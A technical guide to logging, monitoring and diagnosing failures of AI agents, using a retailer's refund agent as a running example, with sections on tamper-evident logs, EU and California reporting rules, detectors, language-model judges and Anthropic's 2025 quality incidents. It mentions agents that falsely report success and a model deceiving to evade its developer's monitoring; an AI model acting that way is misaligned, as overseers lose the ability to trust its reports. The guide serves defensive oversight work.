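Suppose someone changes the amount in entry 2 to 3900 to hide the overpayment. An engineer who recalculates that entry's fingerprint gets 51be instead of 7c09. If the culprit replaces 7c09 with 51be, the third fingerprint no longer fits, so they have to recalculate that too. A person with full control of the store can do this for the whole chain. The retailer should therefore regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a place that nobody with access to the store can change. Once e2d5 is recorded there, a rewritten chain will end in a value that doesn't match it. Entries added since the last copy remain unprotected.

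A chain can't show that an entry was correct when it was logged. If a bug in the tool wrapper logs the wrong amount, the chain preserves the error.

Chains also complicate deletion, because removing a customer's message from an entry changes the entry's fingerprint. Developers can avoid this by storing the message separately and putting only its fingerprint in the chain. The retailer can then delete the message without breaking the chain. Short messages need a random string added before hashing, and the retailer deletes that string along with the message. Otherwise, someone could guess the deleted text and confirm the guess by comparing its hash with the fingerprint in the chain.

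### Which runs to keep

Storage costs are a weak reason to discard short runs. If a refund trace takes up 50 kilobytes, 20,000 traces a week add up to one gigabyte, or 26 gigabytes over six months. Storage costs matter more for coding agents with hundreds of steps per run, or for services with millions of conversations.

Tracing software can decide whether to keep a run when it starts or after it ends. Deciding at the start uses few resources but can't account for what happens later. Deciding at the end, known as tail sampling, means holding every span until the run finishes. The software can then keep every run that ended in an error or a handover to a person, as well as the runs that move money and a random share of the rest. It should make one decision for each whole trace, because otherwise it might keep the refund agent's part of a case and discard the triage agent's.

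Suppose the retailer has another agent that answers customers' questions in 100,000 runs a week. The retailer keeps the traces of all 2,000 runs that end in an error and a random 5% of the other 98,000, 6,900 in total. If a customer later complains about a wrong answer in a run that ended without an error, there is a 95% chance that the trace is gone. Keeping every trace for two weeks before sampling would help if most complaints arrive within that time.

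Runs with errors also make up 29% of the stored runs but only 2% of all runs, so an analyst estimating how common a problem is has to count each randomly kept run 20 times. If reviewers find 10 wrong answers among the 4,900 sampled runs, the best estimate for the 98,000 they were drawn from is 200, but the true number could plausibly be from about 100 to 370.

The random share shouldn't be too small, because engineers need ordinary runs to compare with the failed ones. Keeping the structure of every run as well takes little extra storage and at least shows how many runs used each version of a prompt.

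### Legal duties to keep logs

The logging rules in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. According to a European Commission FAQ, the Act has no separate category for agents, and its rules for AI systems apply to them. A system can be high-risk because of a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as employment or law enforcement, or because it is part of a regulated product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device. The refund agent probably fits neither description, but an agent that screened the retailer's job applicants would very probably be high-risk.

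Providers and deployers have different duties. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes providers as those who develop a system, or have it developed, and sell it or put it into service under their own name. Deployers use a system in their work. A retailer that built its own screening agent would be both.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Everyone else has to work out which events are relevant. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come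 from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, if a manager approves the screening agent's rejections, a log of the agent alone wouldn't show whether the manager looked at the applications.

Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both periods must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially data protection law, can change them. Thirty days would therefore normally be too short for any content in the required logs.

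None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Agent developers often change models, prompts and tools, so they may soon lose the exemption.

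The same regulation gives the Commission's AI Office power over most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and over those built into very large online platforms. The Office can order their operators to retain any data it needs to check compliance, so operators should be able to suspend automatic deletion at short notice.

For the refund agent, data protection law probably matters more than any of this, because it limits how much personal data the retailer may keep and for how long.

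### Legal duties to report incidents

The EU and California both require some companies to report serious events. The EU rows for high-risk systems follow the European Commission's *Article 73* and Article 26. Latham & Watkins describe the separate EU duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (the most capable models). The California row follows Sidhu and colleagues' account of SB 53, a state law on companies that train such models, known as frontier developers.

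| Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU: provider of a high-risk system | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 if a person died; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU: deployer of a high-risk system | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately |
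| EU: provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and national authorities | Without undue delay |
| California: frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One overpaid kettle refund is far below this threshold, and so are a week's 40 overpayments combined.

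artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the start date of the duty on high-risk systems as 2 August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus did not move it. But the duty probably has no practical effect until December 2027 at the earliest, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply before then. The exemption for existing systems supports this reading, because it covers the whole Act apart from its list of banned practices.

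A provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate, but it has to inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. Testing a new prompt on the live agent might count as such a change. Engineers can avoid this problem by using recorded runs to test their ideas on a copy of the agent.

SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

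- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

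A developer must report this last kind of incident even if nobody has been harmed, and doing so would be very hard without logs that the model can't alter. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Neither definition covers a retailer that only rents a model.

### What incident reports leave out

Sidhu and colleagues compared reporting frameworks from the European Commission, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They found no agreement on whether a report should give enough detail to establish the cause or just flag an event for investigation. The Commission asks for a likely cause at first and the root cause in the final report, while the OECD and CSET ask for detailed causal categories from the start. The Commission's approach seems more realistic for agents, since an engineer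 may need weeks to establish which component failed.

The Commission asks when an incident ended but doesn't define the end. For the retailer, it could be the day engineers corrected the template or the day the last customer returned the money. It is also unclear whether 40 faulty refunds are one incident or 40, and how a report should divide responsibility between several interacting systems. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that defines the end as the return to normal functioning and lets people mark dates as known, estimated or unknown. It requires the model's name and version but has no field for the version of the prompt or the tool descriptions, so the retailer would have to describe the cause of the kettle refund in free text.

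Incident reporting rules mostly leave out near misses. If a guard blocked a mistaken payment, the EU's definition of an incident would not cover it, although the same fault could cause harm elsewhere. Other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Some researchers want mandatory reports of all incidents and near misses, partly because harms that look minor individually can be severe in total. Others worry about the burden on companies and authorities. A company can avoid much of this dispute by recording near misses internally, where each entry takes little effort.

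Incidents that nobody notices are probably the largest omission, because most of the deadlines start only when someone becomes aware of the event. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That study could include only incidents that people or monitors had detected.

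## Detecting failures in live use

The retailer's staff cannot read 20,000 refund traces a week, so software has to select the runs that need attention. It can look for technical errors, unusual counts, broken rules and later complaints, or it can have a language model judge each trace. Error codes take almost no work to collect and are easy to interpret. Using a model to judge traces requires at least one extra model call per run and gives wrong results more often.

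These signals work best when the harness has recorded the run. The retailer can check whether runs are being recorded by matching its payment ledger against its traces every day, since a payment without a trace means that something used the payment tool without being logged. In 2026, an outside review by the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI was not monitoring parts of its agents' activity.

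### Technical errors

Exceptions, timeouts and error codes reveal outages, expired credentials and mismatched interfaces. In an example from Wang, Pei and colleagues, one agent in a multi-agent refund system returned a field called "reason" where the payment interface required a "refund reason code", and the interface rejected the request with error code 400. An engineer can find this kind of fault by searching the log for the code.

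A single error rarely justifies an alert, because agents often retry and succeed. Operators alert on the error rate instead. If 1% of the retailer's payment calls normally fail, it sees about 1.2 failures an hour. Six or more failures in one hour would happen by chance about once a month, so six is a reasonable limit. A limit of three would cause about three false alarms a day.

Silent failures produce no error code. Wang, Pei and colleagues describe an expenses agent that classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, with every span in the trace marked successful.

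In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) measured how well several signals separate failed runs from successful ones. Their agents, mostly small open models, served simulated airline and retail customers, and the final state of a database determined whether each run had succeeded. They scored each signal by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one. The presence of a tool error scored 0.68, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

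### Counters for cost, length and repetition

Operators can detect stuck agents by counting the tokens, steps and repeated calls in each run and flagging runs that exceed a limit, often the average plus a few standard deviations. These limits miss faults that don't raise the counts, such as an incorrect refund issued with the normal number of calls.

Repetition is hard to interpret because some of it is useful. An agent that looks up ten share prices calls the same tool ten times and makes progress each time. George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, tried to distinguish useful repetition from wasteful loops. They ran a stock-market assistant 1,575 times and found wasteful loops in 57 of those runs.

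Counting repeated sequences of calls caught 88% of the loops, but only 30% of the runs it flagged contained one. Comparing the content of outputs caught 91%, but only 16% of its alarms were real, partly because the price histories of two companies can look alike to the software. Requiring both signs caught 86% of the loops, and 62% of the alarms were real, which amounts to about 49 loops caught and 30 false alarms. George and colleagues chose the limits that worked best on these same runs, so the detectors would probably do worse on a new system. The combined method classified 98% of all runs correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have classified 96% correctly.

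*When Agents Do Not Stop*, a 2026 paper, presents a scanner that examines an agent's source code rather than its live behavior. The scanner searches for paths that could repeat a costly action without an effective stop.

Limits on transcript length have to fit the task. In Naagarajan and Streif's airline runs, length predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.74, because failing agents worked longer before they gave up. In the retail runs, the AUROC was 0.46, because failing runs were slightly shorter. A single limit for both tasks would have flagged many good airline runs and missed most retail failures.

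Wang, Sun and colleagues found nine studies of anomaly detection in agent traces. Five cover safety risks, two cover failed execution and two cover both. Six of the methods classify the whole run without identifying the step at fault, and only four can work during the run. An operator who wants to stop a payment before it is sent therefore has few methods to choose from.

In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) extracted 16 features from each trace, such as the number of steps, tokens used and duration. A classifier trained on labeled runs was right 98% of the time for a stock-market assistant and 95% for a writing assistant. A second method, which learned only from normal runs, reached 96% and 90%.

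These scores are weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect failures like the kettle refund. A script labeled a run anomalous if it left the path an expert had expected, called any agent or tool more than once, or recorded an error. The classifier's inputs included the number of steps and the number of different steps in each run, so it could largely relearn the script's rule. About a quarter of the stock-market runs contained recorded errors, so they weren't silent in the sense used here. The 13 anomalies the classifier missed, out of 438 in its test set, tended to be short runs that took a wrong path without loops or errors, the kind closest to a real silent failure.

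### Fixed checks on actions and results

A fixed check compares what the agent did with a rule or an independent record. For the kettle refund, a few lines of code can compare the 48213 cents paid with the 3900 cents on the order. The same comparison can run before the payment as a guard or afterwards as a detector.

The wording of the rule determines which faults it catches. "Never refund more than the price" would stop the kettle refund. But if order 48213 had been for a €700 television, the same fault would refund only €482.13, and the rule would allow it. "Refund exactly the price" catches both cases but also flags partial refunds and returned shipping costs. The retailer can run a draft rule over last month's refunds, see which legitimate ones it flags, and write exceptions for the common types. The alert threshold is then a tolerance in euros, and a single violation is enough to trigger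 an alarm.

Checks can also cover the order of actions. For example, a rule can allow a scheduling agent to cancel an appointment only after it has confirmed a new one. Another check is whether the ledger has an entry for the refund whenever the agent's closing message mentions one, which would catch many of the false assurances that Advani counted.

Fixed checks miss failures that nobody anticipated, although engineers can add a detector for a known class of bug after an incident. Fixed checks are also poor at questions of judgment, such as whether a sightseeing tour was part of a conference.

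### Reversals and complaints

Later outcomes, such as complaints, reversed payments and cases that customers reopen, can reveal failures that nobody predicted. They also show whether a failure mattered to a customer.

Complaints also arrive late and are more likely for some errors than others. A customer who gets €10 for a €39 kettle will probably complain, while one who gets €482.13 has little reason to. The retailer's accounts might not reveal the fault either. If the average refund is €40, weekly refunds total €800,000. Forty overpayments of about €500 add €20,000, or 2.5%, which could look like a normal busy week.

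To set a threshold, the retailer should count complaints by the date of the run and compare weekly counts after the same amount of time has passed since each week. Otherwise last week's runs will tend to look better than last month's, because some complaints about last week's runs haven't arrived yet.

### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that receives a trace and a list of criteria and returns a verdict or a score. It can assess things that are hard to put into a rule, such as whether the agent understood a user's complaint. The main difficulty is that most runs are fine, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

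Suppose the retailer's judge catches 90% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. Each week it raises 36 true alarms and about 399 false ones. If p is the share of runs that are faulty, r the share of those that the judge catches and f the share of good runs it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)) = 0.0018 / (0.0018 + 0.01996) ≈ 8%

Catching every faulty run would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 9%. For half of the alarms to be real, the judge could flag no more than 0.18% of good runs. Pathak and colleagues' best classifier raised one false alarm in about 270 normal test runs. At that rate, the retailer would get about 74 false alarms and 39 true ones a week, but one false alarm is too few to estimate the rate well.

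The table compares the judge with two alternatives, assuming that checking refunds against orders also flags ten legitimate refunds a week and that reviewers recognize every fault they see.

| Method | Runs to review each week | Faulty refunds found | Reviews per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% of runs | 1,000 | 2 on average | 500 |
| Judge | 435 | 36 | 12 |
| Comparison of refund and order | 50 | 40 | 1.25 |

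For this fault, the fixed check is clearly the best of the three methods. The judge does much better than random review, but reviewers who see 11 false alarms for every real fault may stop reading carefully. The random sample would miss all 40 faults in about 13% of weeks (0.95⁴⁰). Reviewing some random runs is still worthwhile, because they can reveal kinds of failure that neither the fixed check nor the judge was designed to find.

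#### Setting the threshold

If the judge returns a score, the retailer has to decide how high a score triggers an alarm. Naagarajan and Streif set the limit for their own detector without labeled failures. They scored runs known to be good and chose the limit that 10% of them exceeded.

A false-alarm limit of 10% is far too loose for rare faults. By Naagarajan and Streif's figures, a quarter of the alarms would be real if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be real if 1% of runs failed. These figures imply that the detector catches about 63% of failures. At the retailer, about 2,000 alarms a week would include 25 faulty refunds. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a detector to rank runs for human review.

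The retailer could base the limit on how many runs its staff can review. If that is 100 a week, the limit should flag about 0.5% of good runs. Estimating such a limit takes several thousand good runs, because only five in a thousand lie above it. Raising the limit further would flag fewer good runs but also catch fewer faults.

#### How well judges recognize failure

Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on runs in which the agent had falsely reported success. Advani tried five kinds of prompt and also gave the judges the full task specification, but no judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. Judges gave higher completion scores to runs with confident closing phrases, regardless of the outcome. In a second set of runs, where agents operated apps and wrote no closing message, the best judge scored 0.54. In these runs, the judges tended to give credit for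 long sequences of actions.

Simple classifiers based on counts of words or calls scored 0.83 and 0.95 on tasks outside their training data. For the same number of flagged runs, they found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. However, they were trained on hundreds of labeled failures from the same benchmark, which a new system wouldn't have.

The judge in Naagarajan and Streif's study, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, labelled 99% of runs as failures, and its scores ranked the runs no better than chance. A successful run and a failed one could end with the same polite handover to a person but leave the database in different states. The study's best signal, with an AUROC of 0.79, came from the agent model's activations (the internal numbers it computes before each action), which a retailer that rents its model cannot see.

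Most of the judges in the two studies date from 2024 or 2025, and current models would very probably do better. But no judge can reliably detect a wrong payment from a conversation that omits the amount. The retailer should give the judge the tool arguments, the tool results and the matching ledger entry.

Wang, Sun and colleagues note that many methods shorten or filter long traces before judging them, and that the judge cannot recover the evidence this removes. They add that some failures arise from the interaction between agents. The judge should therefore receive the triage agent's run together with the refund agent's, and both are short enough to include in full.

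### Measuring a judge against human labels

Before relying on a judge, the retailer has to compare its verdicts with those of people. Simple agreement is a poor measure when faults are rare. A judge that approved every refund would agree with a perfect reviewer 99.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side gives each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the judge that approves everything gets 0.

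*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with reference labels on three public benchmarks, using about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers, agreement was 79–85% but kappa was only 0.38–0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can explain only part of it, because with three equally common labels (first answer, second answer, tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the rest probably arises because their agreement figures exclude comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them.

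Two of their other findings matter more for choosing a judge. Results on one benchmark often didn't carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, whose answers are objectively right or wrong. Consistency also didn't guarantee quality. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when asked again, but it favored one position enough to shift that position's share of wins 19 percentage points from an even split.

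Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before using a judge:

- Report kappa alongside simple agreement.
- Swap the order of the answers and see whether the verdict changes.
- Repeat the test at least three times.
- Use at least two benchmarks of different kinds.
- Look for position bias if the verdicts hardly vary between repeats.

They tested judges on pairs of answers, so the results don't transfer to judges of agent traces. A trace has no second answer to swap with the first, but the retailer can delete the agent's closing message and run the judge again. If the verdict on a payment changes, the judge was probably relying on the message instead of the payment.

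Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common faults are. The retailer's judge catches 90% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. With those same rates, its kappa would be 0.88 on a test set in which half of the runs were faulty, but 0.15 on live traffic, where faults are much rarer. Reporting the two rates separately is clearer.

#### Which runs to label

Labeling a random sample wastes most of the effort on easy cases. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of language models for finance, used labels more efficiently by oversampling answers on which two judges disagreed. The judges assessed the same 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labeled all 252 and another 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing either verdict. After weighting each group by its share of the 3,000 answers, the researchers found that one judge agreed with the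 human on 91.4% of answers and the other on 90.0%.

The retailer could label all 435 flagged runs and a random 1,000 of the 19,565 others. The flagged runs give a good estimate of the false alarms. The random sample gives much less information about missed faults, because only four of the unflagged runs contain one, and there is an 81% chance that the sample includes none of them. Finding none in 1,000 would still be compatible with almost 60 missed faults, which would mean the judge catches only 38% of faults. The retailer can estimate the judge's catch rate better by planting faults in copies of recorded runs, although planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

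#### Which people to ask

A judge's measured agreement with humans can depend heavily on which humans review the outputs. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. Its scores correlated at 0.43–0.61 with those of three experts but only 0.03–0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Both groups' combined ratings were reliable, so noise alone doesn't explain the low correlations. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, and the clinicians agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.47).

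For refunds, the reviewers should be people who know the refund policy and can see the ledger. Their questions should be as factual as possible. "Does the amount paid match the order?" is better than "Was this handled well?" In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), LLM judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other on the quality of the answer, but only 58% and 66% as much on two more subjective criteria.

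### Detecting gradual decline

Some failures appear as a slow rise in a rate, without any single alarming day. A cumulative-sum chart detects such a rise by adding up small excesses over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is today's count, μ is the normal average, and k is an allowance that keeps ordinary variation from building up. The sum S cannot fall below zero, so a month of low counts doesn't hide a later week of high ones. An alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit, h. Common choices are half a standard deviation for k and four or five standard deviations for h.

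Suppose the retailer's staff normally correct 20 refunds a day, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The retailer sets h to 20 and k to 2, so each day it adds the count minus 22 to the running total. From day 4, the true average rises to about 26.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 19 | 23 | 18 | 25 | 27 | 24 | 28 | 26 | 27 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 20 | 25 |

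The alarm comes on day 9, the sixth day of the decline. A three-standard-deviation limit on each day's count would be about 33, and no day came close. With these settings, chance alone would trigger the cumulative chart roughly once a year. A higher h would make false alarms rarer and detection slower. If the number of refunds varies a lot from day to day, μ should be the count expected for that day's volume.

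The chart detects only changes. If the refund fault was already present when the retailer measured its normal average, the 40 faulty runs a week are included in μ and will never raise an alarm.

Charts also make imprecise judges more useful. The retailer's judge flags about 435 runs a week. If the number of faulty runs doubled to 80, the judge would flag about 470. A cumulative chart of the weekly total would typically detect that rise within a month or so, even though most flags would still be false.

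This works only if the judge stays the same. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, replacing one judge with the other raised scores by four to fifteen points on identical answers. The retailer should keep a fixed set of labeled traces and run the judge on them whenever its model or prompt changes. Weekly runs would also help detect changes the provider doesn't announce.

### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

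In August and September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Complaints from users, rather than the company's own checks, led Anthropic to investigate. Its review gives these dates and figures:

| Fault | Duration | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August to 4 September, with repairs on some platforms continuing after 16 September | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August |
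| A wrong server setting produced out-of-place characters | 25 August to 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; no percentage published |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | No percentage published |

Anthropic reported that about 30% of users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's. Anthropic did not publish a total number of affected requests.

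The compiler bug had the longest history. Claude's probabilities for the next token are spread over several chips, which have to agree on the most probable tokens. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a compiler that ran some calculations at a higher precision than others, so the calculations disagreed about which token was most probable. In August 2025, they fixed the precision and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. With some batch sizes and models, a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens could pick entirely the wrong ones. This bug could appear or vanish depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on.

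The first complaints came in early August and looked like normal variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply the same day, but nobody immediately connected them to the change. On 9 September, Willison (2025) quoted a company notice that listed two problems as resolved. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that three days later the company found the second problem had also affected Opus 3. The company closed the incident on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

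Before and during releases, Anthropic had used benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. The review gives several reasons why these were not enough:

- Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass an evaluation.
- The evaluations were too noisy to reveal small declines.
- Each fault had different symptoms and rates on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.
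- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

Sampling noise can hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests and cuts the success rate on those from 80% to 40%. The average success rate falls by about 0.3 percentage points. An evaluation with 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it could not reliably detect the decline.

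Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, where they can catch routing errors. It also added a fixed test for unexpected characters to its release process. Such a test suits faults like the one that put Thai text into English answers. Anthropic also planned to develop better tools for investigating user reports.

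A customer can do something similar on a small scale. Each day, the retailer could send 200 recorded refund requests to the model through the same service as its live traffic, using recorded tool results so that no money moves. It would check the proposed payments against the known correct amounts and plot the failures on a cumulative chart. It should send each request in a separate session, because Anthropic's routing tended to keep a session on the same server. A fault affecting 16% of requests would reach about 32 of the 200 and would probably show up within days if it often changed the payment. A fault affecting 0.8% would reach only one or two, and the retailer would most likely miss it.

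## Finding the cause of a failure

The retailer can find its 40 wrong refunds each week by comparing payments with orders, but this doesn't show what caused them. Guessing at the cause is slow, because the engineer needs about a day of live traffic to tell that a guess was wrong, and the agent issues six more wrong refunds in that time.

### The steps of an investigation

An engineer can work through a failure in this order:

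1. Preserve the evidence. Copy the traces of the faulty runs to a case file, with the exact versions of the prompt, tool descriptions, harness and model. If money is still going out, block the payments first, but keep the faulty configuration for later tests.
2. Build a timeline of the run, and another of the days around the first failure.
3. List everything that changed shortly before that failure.
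4. Find the decisive step in the run.
5. Write down at least two explanations and what each one predicts.
6. Test the explanations by changing one thing at a time and re-running.

Language models are good at reconstructing the timeline of a failure. *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 talk by Palcuie, an engineer on Anthropic's reliability team, describes services spread over several clouds, each with its own style of log, with only a trace identifier in common. Palcuie used to open each log in a separate window, but now asks Claude to follow one request through all of them. In one example, the request had bounced between three servers until a ten-second limit expired, so the error appeared at the entry point although the delay arose further back.

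Models can also search a list of changes quickly. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer learned one evening that about 44 tests of a new service weren't running. Claude found that they had disappeared that morning, when someone turned on a feature flag (a switch that activates software without a new release). Palcuie's team keeps a hand-picked record of major changes across the company for this purpose. For an agent, the record should cover prompts, tool descriptions, model versions and the format of the data the agent reads.

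The list can reveal more than one cause. For example, Willison (2026) attributed the complaints about Claude Code that spring to three faults in the harness.

### Testing explanations by re-running

Suppose the retailer's list has two entries for the week the faults began. On Monday, developers released a new template that describes the payment field as "the order value" instead of "refund amount in cents". On Tuesday, they changed the look-up tool so that its results begin with the order number instead of the price. The first wrong refund came on Wednesday. The new description may have misled the model, or the model may sometimes take the first number in the result. The developers can't tell from the logs which explanation is right, because every run since Wednesday has had both changes.

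A controlled re-run can. The engineer takes the recorded input of the second model call from each of the 40 faulty runs and sends it to the model 50 times, which makes 2,000 calls. The engineer then does the same with the old description, with the old result format, and with both. Nothing else in the input changes and the harness never passes the answers to the payment tool, so no money moves. The (invented) counts of wrong amounts might look like this:

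| Description of the payment field | Result begins with order number | Result begins with price |
|---|---|---|
| "the order value" | 118 of 2,000 | 112 of 2,000 |
| "refund amount in cents" | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 |

The description clearly matters. The order of the result makes a difference of only six faults, which could easily be chance. Zero faults in 2,000 calls makes a rate above about 0.15% unlikely (by the rule of thumb of 3 divided by the number of trials), though the rate may not be zero. The rate with the faulty description is 5.9%, far above the 0.2% in live traffic, because these 40 inputs have all led to a fault before and are probably more prone to it than most.

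The zeros would mean little without the unchanged condition, at the top left. If the original input had also produced no faults in 2,000 calls, the re-run would have failed to reproduce the problem, and any change would have looked like a fix. This condition is easy to skip because it seems to repeat what the engineer already knows.

A change can stop a fault without reversing its cause. Adding "check every amount twice" to the prompt might also bring the count to zero, even though the lack of that sentence didn't cause the problem. The evidence is stronger if removing the suspected cause stops the fault and introducing it produces the fault. Here, the engineer could put the words "the order value" into the old template and see whether the fault appears.

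### The first mistake and the decisive step

The earliest error message in a trace is a natural place to start reading, but it often comes too late. The first mistake can also be the wrong place to stop. Suppose the retailer has added a checking agent that must approve each refund, and the kettle refund goes like this:

1. The look-up tool returns the order: number 48213, one kettle, €39.00.
2. The refund agent proposes a refund of 48213 cents.
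3. The checking agent searches the order for 48213, finds it, and approves the refund.
4. The harness pays.
5. The accounting system rejects the entry, because the refund is larger than the sale.

The only technical error is in step 5, after the money has left. The first mistake is in step 2, but the system could still have recovered then, since the checking agent was there to catch wrong amounts. Step 3 is the decisive step because the failure became unavoidable there. An engineer who stopped at step 2 would correct the description of the payment field but leave in place a checker that approves any number that appears anywhere in the order.

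Researchers don't all define the decisive step this way. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, imagine replacing the action at step t with a correct one and letting the later steps follow from it. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, their decisive step is

t* = the smallest t for which Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

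Correcting either step 2 (the refund agent's proposal) or step 3 (the failed check) would have prevented the overpayment. This rule selects step 2 because it is earlier. Chen and colleagues, who built the TraceElephant collection, would select step 3. The same diagnosis could therefore count as right in one benchmark and wrong in the other. The disagreement does not harm the retailer as long as the engineer records and fixes both steps.

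### Having a model read the log

Zhang and colleagues' definition depends on an imagined correction, and in practice people apply it by reading the failed run. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the 184 failed runs in the Who&When collection, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

The simplest way to automate this work is to give a language model the log and ask which agent and which step were responsible for the failure. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first, the model received the whole log at once. In the second, it received one step at a time and stopped at the first step it judged to be a mistake. In the third, it chose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake, then repeated this with the chosen half until one step was left. The table gives the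 results when the model didn't have the correct answer to the task, as is usual with a live failure. The generated teams came from Captain-Agent.

| Method | Agent correct, generated teams | Agent correct, Magentic-One | Step correct, generated teams | Step correct, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |
| Whole log | 51% | 53% | 14% | 4% |
| Step by step | 26% | 33% | 15% | 9% |
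| By halves | 30% | 36% | 17% | 7% |

Reading the whole log was the best way to find the responsible agent, probably because identifying the agent requires comparing what several agents did. None of the methods found the faulty step reliably. On the generated teams they all did worse than guessing, and on Magentic-One the step-by-step method's lead comes from about three runs. That method also stops at the first apparent mistake, so it never reaches a later check that should have caught the mistake.

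All three methods did worse on long logs, and they found almost none of the decisive steps in the longest Magentic-One runs, which had 93 to 130 steps. Whole-log reading still landed within five steps of the right one in 43% of the Magentic-One runs, against 34% for step-by-step reading. Getting that close would save a person a lot of reading in a 100-step run, but none in a refund run, which has only five calls.

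Zhang and colleagues also combined two of the methods. GPT-4o first read the whole log to identify the agent responsible, then examined only that agent's steps. This raised accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure to 12%, but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the whole log once.

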